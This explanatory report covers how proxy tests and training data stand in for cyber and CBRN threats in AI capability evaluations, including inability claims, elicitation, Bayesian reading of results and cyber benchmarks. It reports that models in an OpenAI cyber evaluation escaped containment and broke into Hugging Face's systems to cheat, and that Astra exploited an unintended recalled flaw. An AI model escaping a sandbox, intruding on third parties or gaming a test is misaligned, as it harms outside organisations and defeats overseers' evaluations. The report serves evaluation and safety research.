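# How closely harmless tests and training data can stand in for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear threats

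## Why dangerous abilities are tested by proxy

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually checks whether the model could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Developers and governments watch most closely for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Almost all of this testing uses harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones in some way, with no real weapon or victim. The evaluators, who may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside research group, infer from the results how much the model would help an attacker.

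Evaluators have three main methods: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In an automated assessment, software gives the model questions or tasks and marks the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with only the internet. The difference in how well they do is the model's *uplift*. Scores on automated assessments mean little by themselves, so evaluators like to compare them with an *expert baseline*, the score that human specialists reach on the same test.

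### The claim that a model lacks an ability

The test results matter because companies have tied decisions to them. Since the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, many developers have published if-then policies: if a model's measured abilities cross a stated threshold, the company adds stated safeguards or holds the model back. According to Zhang, nearly all of these policies have thresholds for CBRN and for cyberattacks. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act also require developers to document how they manage such risks, though governments have so far mostly demanded openness and left the technical work to the companies. These policies and laws rely on accurate tests. In *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for research proposals, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving doubted that the tests were mature enough.

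When a model stays below a threshold, the developer's case for releasing it rests on an *inability claim*, which holds that the model is safe to release because it lacks the dangerous ability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give the claim the form "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The reference to safeguards separates this claim from a *control* argument, in which the model could do X but the company's filters would stop it. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. Inability means that the robber is an infant, and control means that the robber is in jail. Inability is easier to defend because the safeguards in a control argument have to keep working for as long as the model is in use, while people look for ways around them.

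By late 2026 the leading companies could no longer make every such claim. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in preparation, had reached the level of cyber ability that its policy labels Critical. A model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating on 3 September. The company released Astra that day with stronger safeguards, relying on a control argument.

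Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concedes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. The company still holds, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agreed but noted that this conclusion may rest on the judgment of fewer than ten experts.

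One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but it is hard for any test to show that it can't, because a failure may be due to the particular people and tools involved. David Krueger, a machine learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out that a model had crossed its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

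### Why nobody runs the decisive test

Giving a model to willing attackers and seeing whether they succeed would come close to settling how dangerous it is, but no responsible evaluator can run that experiment. A successful attack would be the catastrophe the test was meant to prevent, and even the early steps could put dangerous instructions or materials into people's hands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes more narrowly that testing for some dangerous abilities might mean prompting a model to do part of the work of weapons development.

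Tests with no harmful purpose can go wrong too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the episode and argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after such containment failures evaluators should not try to make them do so.

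Evaluators therefore use a *proxy*, which is a harmless task, question set or body of training text that stands in for a dangerous one. In one example from *Safety Cases*, the proxy for a terrorist seeking a chatbot's help with a bioweapon is a set of questions related to bioweapon development, with a pass mark of 50 percent. In another, the proxy for an AI system breaking into a laboratory's servers is the task of spotting weaknesses in login security from a list of relevant information.

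*Proxy fidelity* is how well results on the proxy predict what would happen on the dangerous task. The nearest established term is construct validity, which Coefficient Giving defines to mean that high scores should go with high real-world performance, and low scores with low. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability depends on the link between low scores and low performance. A model that cannot answer undergraduate questions about viruses would be a poor guide in a virology laboratory, so failing this easy proxy is decent evidence of inability. Passing it is very weak evidence of danger, because plenty of people who could never make a weapon pass it as well. Passing a very hard proxy is cause for alarm, but failing it may only mean that the proxy is harder than the dangerous task. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of proxy with expert opinion or with experiments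 that establish a baseline.

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer, misreads a clumsy prompt or runs out of time. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Without it, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. One of the Mythos 5.1 tests, a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences, allowed human participants two to three hours. The model got two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would cost a customer about $50. The outside reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and suspected that a larger budget might have raised the model's score.

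### Testing on a proxy and training on one

For an inability claim, the most demanding kind of elicitation is *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a chosen, usually smaller, set of material. *Safety Cases* requires that a model still fail the proxy tasks after developers have fine-tuned it to do them. It suggests that red-teamers carry out the tasks themselves and that developers train the model on these demonstrations before testing it again. If the score rises sharply, the inability claim fails, because the model either already had the ability or could gain it with little effort.

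Evaluators can use a proxy as test material, to measure a model's current abilities, or as training material, to see how far someone else could raise those abilities. A set of questions that suits one use may be useless for the other. A short multiple-choice quiz can measure what a model has already learned, but it contains little to learn from, and the model's score on it is worthless once the model has practised on it. Fidelity also needs a separate check for each use, because a test can measure dangerous skill well even when training on the same harmless material barely improves that skill.

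How much retraining by outsiders matters depends on the kind of release. A closed model stays on servers the company controls, so staff can watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stress that releasing the weights cannot be reversed. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot call back the copies of an open one.

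People who download a model can also change it. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. They want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through fine-tuning, even if the released version looks harmless. Retraining the largest models takes money and expertise, but a single capable group can strip out the safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. A developer who wants to claim that an open model lacks a dangerous ability therefore first has to modify the model as such a group would, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did for OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

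Open models trail closed ones by six months to a year, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Zhang cites. If that lag still holds, freely downloadable models with cyber skills like Astra's could arrive during 2027. Their developers will not be able to make a control argument, because they cannot enforce safeguards on somebody else's computer. Some developers already release models in stages. For example, vetted security partners examined Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before the company published the full weights.

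### What stands between a person and each kind of attack

CSIS compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder, with the harmful outcome at the top. A state or trained specialist starts with many of the rungs in place, while a novice has few. AI can supply some of the missing rungs, but the danger a model poses depends heavily on those it cannot supply, such as materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

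**Cyber.** The feared outcome is the compromise of systems that many people depend on, such as a power grid or a hospital network. The main obstacle is the software skill needed to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, and move from one machine to the next. All of this happens on computers, where models can act directly, and their training has included a great deal of code. Goemans and colleagues consider one scenario in which a person with no technical expertise becomes as effective as an apprentice security specialist against critical national infrastructure. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so an attacker's success also depends on exploiting a flaw before defenders repair it.

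**Biology.** The fear is the release of a lethal pathogen, at worst one that starts a pandemic. Models already supply much of the book knowledge. Laboratory work is the larger obstacle, because somebody has to obtain the materials, keep living things alive and uncontaminated, and notice when an experiment is going wrong. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people have not written down or cannot fully put into words. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. That took resources a novice working at home doesn't have: expert staff, specially trained models, commercial-grade DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening.

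**Chemistry.** A chemical weapon is a poison made and spread in quantities that could kill many people. Its maker has to obtain starting materials, many of which fall under trade controls, synthesise the substance, and then store and handle something that may well kill them. A chemical agent doesn't multiply as a pathogen does, so making enough of it is a further barrier. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system that improves chemical synthesis may serve both medicines and toxic substances. Because of that overlap, evaluators have plenty of harmless chemistry to test with, but suppressing the ability altogether would also hinder work on medicines.

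**Nuclear and radiological.** A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Producing it takes large industrial plants, and governments keep the details of weapon design secret. As CSIS puts it, a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying any centrifuges. A model could be more useful to a state that already has nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", is much simpler. It scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it requires neither fissile material nor classified design knowledge. The main obstacles are the security around radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry, and the danger of handling them. A dirty bomb would also probably do less harm, more through contamination and disruption than mass death.

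Matching the expert baseline on a proxy shows more about a model's dangerous abilities in some domains than in others. A model that matches experts at finding flaws in real software has already done a large part of an attacker's work. A written biology test, however, doesn't cover laboratory work, and an exam in public nuclear physics leaves out nearly everything that stops people from building a bomb.

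Developers have sometimes relied on proxies that are far removed from the ability in question. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices with hands-on laboratory skills. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, it cited three multiple-choice tests because it released the model before its hands-on trial had finished. Tests within one domain also differ widely in how informative they are. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, considers a virology test aimed at tacit knowledge substantially more informative about real danger than textbook-style questions on hazardous topics. Anyone who chooses a proxy or relies on its results has to work out how much of the real attack it covers, and the same score can mean different things in cyber, biology, chemistry and nuclear work.

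## Measuring how close a proxy comes to the threat

In any of the four domains, evaluators can judge a proxy by breaking the threat into steps, marking the steps that the proxy covers, and comparing each of those steps with the part of the test that stands in for it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, includes two questions that help with the comparison, which are whether the test captures every component of the ability and whether it captures only those components. A harmless model may pass a proxy that leaves out a component, because the proxy is easier than the real task. Adding something irrelevant, such as an awkward answer format, makes the proxy harder, so a dangerous model may fail.

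### Breaking the threat into steps

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, advises developers to write a threat profile before they train a model. The profile lists who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how much the model could help with each task, and the harm that could result. The chain for a cyberattack runs from finding a flaw to doing the damage, and the chain for a chemical or biological weapon runs from acquiring materials to releasing the agent, with many smaller steps in between.

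The steps a proxy leaves out can matter more than the ones it covers. In a hypothetical five-step attack, a proxy covers four steps, and the fifth is untested. An attacker who uses the model has a 0.9 chance of completing each covered step, given success at the steps before it, so the chance of completing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the chance of completing the fifth step is 0.05, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If it is 0.9, the attack succeeds about 59 percent of the time. Even a crude test of the fifth step would narrow that range, which more questions about the other four would not do.

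The chance of success at each step also depends on how many times an attacker can try. NIST notes that someone debugging an exploit on their own machine can fail many times with little consequence, but an attack on a closely monitored system may have to work on the first try. A step with a 0.05 chance per attempt has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. That would raise the five-step attack's chance of success from 3 percent to about 42 percent. So the list of steps should include how much time and money a failed attempt takes and how much it risks discovery.

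An unseen step can leave a measurement of uplift unchanged. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express uplift as a ratio, dividing how well people do with the model by how well they do without it. Suppose people without the model have a 0.6 chance at each of the four covered steps. Their chance of completing all four is 0.13, compared with 0.66 with the model, so the ratio is about 5. If the model makes no difference to the fifth step, the ratio for the whole attack is also about 5, however hard that step is. But depending on the fifth step, the attack's chance of success might rise from 0.6 percent to 3 percent, or from 12 percent to 59 percent. Judging the danger from an uplift ratio therefore requires a separate estimate of the steps outside the test.

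### Six points of comparison

For each step that a proxy does cover, the evaluator compares the test with the real thing on six points.

1. The knowledge needed. A textbook question and a specialist's problem may share a subject and little else, and a written test may miss tacit knowledge altogether.
2. The structure and length of the task. Attackers set their own intermediate goals and recover from mistakes over days or months, while a quiz hands the model one tidy question at a time. NIST advises evaluators who squeeze a project of several weeks into a few hours to shrink the task to match.
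3. The medium. A model can carry out a digital task itself, but for a physical one it can usually only advise a person, who may misunderstand the advice or lack the hands to follow it. A simulated laboratory lies somewhere between the two.
4. How success is checked. A break-in either works or fails, and a laboratory can measure whether an experiment worked. An expert who marks written instructions is predicting whether they would work. NIST suggests comparing such marks with the results of uplift trials, to see whether high marks go with practical success.
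5. The surroundings. Real attackers meet people who resist them: defenders watching a network, suppliers who vet their customers, police. Most tests contain nobody of the kind, though some cyber ranges (simulated networks built for practising attacks) include automated defences.
6. Whether any real result exists to check against. This might be an authorised break-in, a trial with a harmless organism or a record of past misuse. If there is none, the evaluator's view of the other five points rests on expert opinion.

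Adding these up into a score out of six would be a mistake, because one bad mismatch can outweigh five good matches. For example, a written question about why a laboratory procedure failed may test exactly the right knowledge. But its author has already noticed the fault, picked out the relevant details and described them in a specialist's terms. A novice with a ruined experiment would have to do all of that before the model could help, and then carry out the correction by hand. The question is therefore a poor proxy for getting the procedure to work, though a good one for diagnosing a fault.

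NIST distinguishes five ways a test can relate to the misuse it represents. In a *close match*, the test is essentially the real task, as when a company authorises an attack on its own IT system. A *safe proxy* removes the danger without changing the skills required, for instance by having people make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one. (This report uses *proxy* more broadly, to cover all five kinds.) A *subtask* is one step in the misuse. Evaluators can also use a task that needs *similar capabilities*, or one that is clearly *simpler* than the misuse.

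Failure at a subtask can be strong evidence that the whole attack would fail, because an attack that requires every step is no more likely to succeed than its least likely step. If an attacker using the model has a 0.05 chance of completing one step, the whole attack has at most a 0.05 chance. That limit no longer holds if the attacker can bypass the step or get help with it from someone else. When tasks only require similar capabilities, the strength of the evidence depends on how similar they are, and NIST would use much less similar tasks only where a large error is acceptable.

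### What a pass or a failure does to the odds

The closer a proxy comes to the threat, the more its result should change anyone's mind. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that before any testing, experts estimate a 0.3 chance that a new model can give the dangerous help. This is like having 1,000 models, of which 300 can give that help and 700 cannot.

On a close proxy, 5 percent of the capable models and 90 percent of the incapable ones might fail, which is 15 capable and 630 incapable models. Only 15 of the 645 models that fail are capable, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is capable from 30 percent to about 2 percent. The other 285 capable models and 70 incapable ones pass, so a pass raises that probability to about 80 percent.

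On a loose proxy, 40 percent of the capable models and 60 percent of the incapable ones might fail. Of the 540 models that fail, 120 would be capable, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is capable from 30 percent to about 22 percent. A pass raises it to only 39 percent. A developer could report either result accurately and still have learned little about whether the model is capable.

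It would take about seven failures on loose proxies to match one failure on the close proxy, assuming the tests' errors are independent. Seven multiple-choice tests written in the same style would probably share errors. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the experts had started at 0.6, as they might for a much stronger model, failure on the close proxy would leave the probability at about 8 percent, more than three times as high as in the original example.

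Nobody knows the failure rates for a catastrophic task, because measuring them would require models already known to be capable or incapable of it. Evaluators have to estimate these rates, and a developer who does so after seeing the score will be tempted to choose a convenient estimate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. It also calls for them to state what evidence would falsify their overall conclusion, and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

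### Does failing an easy test prove more than passing it?

Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the STREAM standard, has argued that a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Suppose a developer worried about biological weapons finds that its model aces a knowledge test. Sceptics can credibly reply that knowing facts is different from planning an experiment. If the model then learns to fix faulty experimental plans, they can reply that a novice wouldn't know what to ask it.

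The argument holds for easy tests that evaluators have run well. It depends on two conditions, and the table uses invented numbers to illustrate what happens when either fails. Every row starts from 30 percent.

| Kind of proxy | Capable models that fail | Incapable models that fail | Probability of capability after a failure | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 5% | 90% | 2% | 80% |
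| Loose | 40% | 60% | 22% | 39% |
| Easy, full elicitation | 1% | 30% | 1% | 38% |
| Easy, poor elicitation | 31% | 51% | 21% | 38% |
| Hard | 60% | 99% | 21% | 94% |

Failing a proxy test is reassuring only if almost every model that could do the dangerous task can pass the test. The easy test with full elicitation meets this condition, so a failure on it is very reassuring and a pass changes little, as Righetti describes. Most models capable of the dangerous task fail the hard test, so a failure on it changes little and a pass is very worrying.

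How hard people find a test is a poor guide to whether it meets this condition. Suppose a student would find a test trivial, but it requires the model to read a blurred photograph of a laboratory instrument. A model that fails because of the photograph might still give an attacker all the help they need, because the attacker can look at the instrument directly.

The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's full ability. In the row for poor elicitation, a refusal, a bad prompt or a missing tool spoils three runs in ten, regardless of what the model can do. Failure on the same easy test, the result on which an inability claim relies, now leaves the probability at 21 percent instead of 1 percent. A pass is still as strong evidence as before, because a spoiled run cannot produce one.

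Righetti's asymmetry has become less useful as models have improved. In its appendix on chemistry and biology, NIST warned in early 2025 that tasks simpler than the misuse often have limited value in those fields, because leading models already match human experts on them. Developers then turn to harder tests, which eventually become harder than the real task, and a model's failure on those is no longer reassuring. Righetti proposes working backwards from a test so realistic that decision-makers would agree in advance to act on a pass. He suggests a large trial in which novices, with or without an AI mentor, try to make a relatively harmless virus in a laboratory. This would be a close proxy, and either result would be informative.

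### Putting a number on closeness

So far, *close* has meant close in an expert's judgment. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring closeness with the *task space*, an approach from experimental social science in which each task is a point whose coordinates describe its features. Their illustration has 18 features: four cognitive ones, such as complexity and length; six fields of knowledge; four kinds of resources; and four aspects of risk, such as how easily others would detect the activity. Experts rate the proxy and the threatening task on every feature, and a formula combines the ratings into a similarity score, giving more weight to the features that matter most in the domain.

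Researchers would then check whether results on the proxy predict results on similar but distinct tasks, and extend the prediction to a more distant dangerous task only if they do. The suggested threshold is an out-of-sample R-squared above 0.25, meaning that the prediction accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results. Researchers calculate an out-of-sample R-squared on cases they didn't use to build the prediction, so a formula can't score well merely by fitting the data it was built from.

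An R-squared of 0.25 is a low bar for a decision about catastrophic risk, since it leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. An appendix to the proposal sets an even lower minimum, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.06.

Getting the data is the harder problem. To learn how similarity relates to predictive power, the protocol in the appendix needs many pairs of tasks, with uplift measured on both the proxy and the dangerous target. No responsible researcher can measure uplift on the target when it is a weapon capable of mass killing. Researchers can show that one harmless task predicts another at a given distance. They then have to assume, with no way to test it using the similarity score, that the pattern holds for harmful tasks, where people hide what they are doing, materials are restricted and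 others try to stop them.

The worked example in the proposal has the same gap. Its proxy is designing a protocol to make a benign protein, and its target is a written plan for acquiring materials with both peaceful and harmful uses, which is still a long way from an attack. The similarity between them is 0.78, which a curve converts into an 88 percent chance that the proxy is valid. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the numbers behind the curve for illustration. With those numbers, even a proxy with a similarity of zero would have a 68 percent chance of counting as valid, so they are unsuitable for a real assessment.

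Existing studies could not yet replace the assumptions. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how models affect people's performance on harmful tasks. Four report no effect size, and only one has published its data. Researchers could validate the task space first in cybersecurity, where they can compare results on practice systems with results from authorised attacks on real ones. In other fields, its main use for now may be to make experts write down, feature by feature, why they think a proxy is close to the threat.

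### Proxies in a written safety argument

A developer who relies on a proxy eventually has to defend it to somebody else. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues structures this defence as a tree of claims. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The claims below it cover particular attack scenarios, then tasks, and finally test scores.

The template introduces the proxy in a step called *substitution*. The developer wants to show that the model cannot help a technical novice find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. They instead argue that a novice using the model would score below the level of an apprentice security specialist on two sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, one that tests finding flaws and one that tests exploiting them. CTF challenges are security puzzles in which breaking into a practice system reveals a hidden string that proves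 success.

The substitution is valid only if the proxy is adequate. In the template, this is a separate claim with two parts: the tasks must strongly predict success at the real activity, and the pass mark must separate people who differ in real ability. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how novices and apprentices score with only internet search. However, volunteers in an experiment may lack a real attacker's motivation and patience.

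Goemans and colleagues also list *defeaters*, ways a claim could turn out to be false. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly. Total scores might hide what a model can do by combining several skills, which is another form of the missing-step problem. Outside reviewers can help with both. The template provides no evidence for one further claim, that the developer has thought of every aspect of the proxy that matters.

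Lower in the tree, the developer must show that weak elicitation did not cause the low score. Evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning on a separate set of practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little gain. Even so, a government with a private collection of software flaws might train the model better than the evaluators could. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend setting the capability threshold low enough that a moderate improvement after release would still leave the model short of the dangerous level.

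The template treats each claim as either true or false, which its creators regard as a weakness. They suggest attaching probabilities to the claims and carrying them up the tree. The arithmetic is the same as for the steps of an attack. If an argument needs five independent claims and each is 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 59 percent. An inability argument can therefore be weak even when each of its claims is likely to be true.

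NIST's guidance gives practical rules for choosing and using proxies, though it has no comparable tree. Developers may start with cheap automated tests and, if the model clearly fails, take that as a sign that it lacks the ability. If the result is unclear or worrying, they should move to more expensive and realistic tests. For attempts to break through a model's safeguards, NIST says any proxy should be "at least as easy to achieve as undesirable real-world outcomes". This is Righetti's condition about difficulty, and it makes as much sense for tests of ability.

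The guidance is voluntary and unfinished. NIST published this second draft in January 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version after the consultation closed that March. NIST published a companion draft on automated tests in January 2026. Its announcement of that draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says such tests cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

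A developer without a laboratory may use one of NIST's shortcuts and compare a new model with an older one whose effects are better known. This needs particular care when the older model is dangerous, because the new one can score lower and still be dangerous. In NIST's example, laboratory trials have found that model A gives enough uplift to matter for making viruses, and model B scores well below A on written questions about laboratory faults. That gap alone doesn't show that B's risk is manageable. The comparison is much safer with a reference model that gave no worrying uplift in the laboratory. If B also scores lower than that model, after equally thorough elicitation, the developer has some real evidence that B can't give worrying uplift either.

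## Choosing cyber targets, from puzzles to real software

People who test a model's hacking ability have more choice of material than people who work on biological, chemical or nuclear threats. They can use a made-up puzzle, an old flaw in a real program, a simulated company network, or the current version of software that people rely on every day. Tests later in this list are generally closer to a real attack and cost more to build and run. All of them are convenient because a computer can usually check whether the break-in worked.

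### Puzzles with a hidden answer

Software marks a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge by checking whether the model has found a hidden string, called the flag. No expert has to read the model's work, the evaluator can run the same challenge hundreds of times, and no real system is at risk. AI companies have widely adopted Cybench, one of the ready-made collections of these challenges, according to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025).

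The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own cyber challenges at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at the top level, called expert. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not on general release, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The model succeeded on expert challenges 73 percent of the time. The main reservation about this figure, given in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is that even expert challenges test only "specific skills in isolation".

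Someone solving a CTF challenge also knows that it contains a weakness and that somebody meant it to be found, whereas an attacker looking at a bank's software knows neither. CTF challenges are therefore an easy proxy, and a failure after thorough elicitation is stronger evidence of inability than a pass is of ability. They remain a sensible first test for small models. *FrontierCyber*, by Irregular, a security lab that tests models for AI companies and governments, presents a replacement but accepts that saturated tests can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level and compare weaker models.

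The strongest models cause *saturation*, scoring so close to the top that the test can no longer be used to tell them apart. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in its set of short challenges, and has timed people on more than a third of the tasks. By its estimates, six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without that limit, success rates are too high for the institute to calculate how long a task must be before models start to fail.

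Irregular's set of 22 short private tasks cannot reliably rank models that solve nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra, solved all 22 at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Astra later solved 20, though it is a much stronger model. Evasion tasks, where the model has to avoid detection, are the only group in which scores could still rise much, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports almost equal scores for the two models on them, at 52 and 51 percent.

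David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). His company's AI agents had passed all of them within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Slater sells AI-run attack testing, so he benefits if the older tests look useless, but OpenAI has acted on the same view. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires an internal CTF set and a public benchmark of web software flaws as saturated.

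### Old flaws in real programs

The next step up uses software that people have run in practice. The evaluator takes an old version of a program, with a flaw that its makers have since fixed, and asks the model to attack it. The code is as large and untidy as real code tends to be, and nobody designed the flaw as an exercise. *CyberGym* collects 1,507 such flaws from 188 projects. *BountyBench* (2025) has only 40, from 25 systems, but it includes the reward attached to each, from $10 to $30,485, which gives a result a rough market price.

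Using real software as a target takes labour, because somebody has to make old software run again, show that the flaw is there, and show that the fix removes it. The BountyBench team wrote and checked code to do all of this.

Attempts on real software are also harder to mark than puzzles. CyberGym counts a success when the model's input reproduces the flaw, typically by crashing the program, which falls far short of breaking in. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore divides the work into 16 stages, from running the flawed lines of code to taking full control of the program. For the harder stages, the grading software sets a new random challenge on each run, which a model can meet only if it has the ability being tested. The model's own account of its progress does not count towards its score. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) similarly tests for five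 intermediate abilities in attacking the cores of Linux and Windows, but does not test a complete attack.

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw. The model receives a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, so it only has to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

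The gap between the models depended heavily on what counted as success. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, then one of the best models on sale to the public, triggered 24 of the 41 flaws, and Mythos Preview triggered 37. But Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 flaws, while Opus 4.7 never did. An evaluator who counted only crashes would have missed most of the difference that matters to an attacker.

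Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run, so three runs on each flaw cost about $25,000 in total. That is expensive for a benchmark but much cheaper than a laboratory trial.

A larger collection, ExploitGym, has 869 known flaws and gives no credit for partial progress. The model has to retrieve a hidden flag from the target, and an AI judge then checks that it used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. Astra succeeded on 42.4 percent and Sol on 30.3 percent. Models taking this test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The version in OpenAI's system card keeps the test environment offline and blocks software installation during a run. Testing with real exploits also requires containment, which takes more effort as models get better.

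### A perfect score and a rebuilt test

On 1 September 2026, less than four months after Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100 percent on it. The model did so even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI itself doubted the score because of possible *contamination*, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data or in sources it can look up. Everything in ExploitBench is public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of these flaws. In one task described in the system card, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different known flaw in the same software and got in through that one.

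OpenAI then built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the two sets of scores.

| | Original ExploitBench | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41, already public | 20, disclosed June to August 2026 |
| Target | V8 on its own | V8 and official releases of Chrome |
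| What earns credit | Each of 16 stages | Full control only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% with looser limits) |

The 61-point difference between 100 and 39 can't be attributed to memory alone, because the two versions differ in several ways besides the age of the flaws.

Partial credit explains part of Sol's fall but none of Astra's, because Astra's perfect score on the original means it took full control on all 41 flaws. The number of attempts could explain much more. On the original, a model gets full marks for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds. The rebuilt score looks like an average over single attempts, since 39 percent of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number. If all 20 flaws were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 39 percent of single attempts would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92 percent of the flaws. If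 it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, extra attempts would make no difference. The scoring rule alone could therefore account for most of the gap or none of it.

The newer targets may also be harder. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow full control under the test's conditions, which would put the highest possible score below 100 percent.

The gap shows that the perfect score does not mean Astra can exploit any V8 flaw it is shown. To find out how much of the fall comes from memory, an evaluator would have to score old and new flaws by the same rule, on the same kind of target, with the same number of attempts. The episode with the recalled flaw is better evidence of contamination than the difference between the two percentages, although it is a single case.

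A score of 39 percent is still worrying, because these flaws had been public for three months at most, and many people take longer than that to update their software. During the test Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorised. Even recalling known flaws is useful to an attacker, since plenty of systems still run old versions. Contamination spoils the old score as a measure of how well a model handles new flaws, but the score is less misleading about the danger to people who never update.

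### Simulated networks

A test on a single program leaves out most of an attack. Real intruders move from one machine to the next, collect passwords and documents, and change their plans when something fails. Cyber ranges test these longer attacks. Experts build them by connecting simulated machines and services into a chain of weaknesses. AISI starts the model inside the network and scores it by the number of steps it completes.

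AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from looking around a company network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The step count is useful because a pass rate alone would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same as models that barely started.

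A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The increase could be partly luck, because with so few attempts, 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

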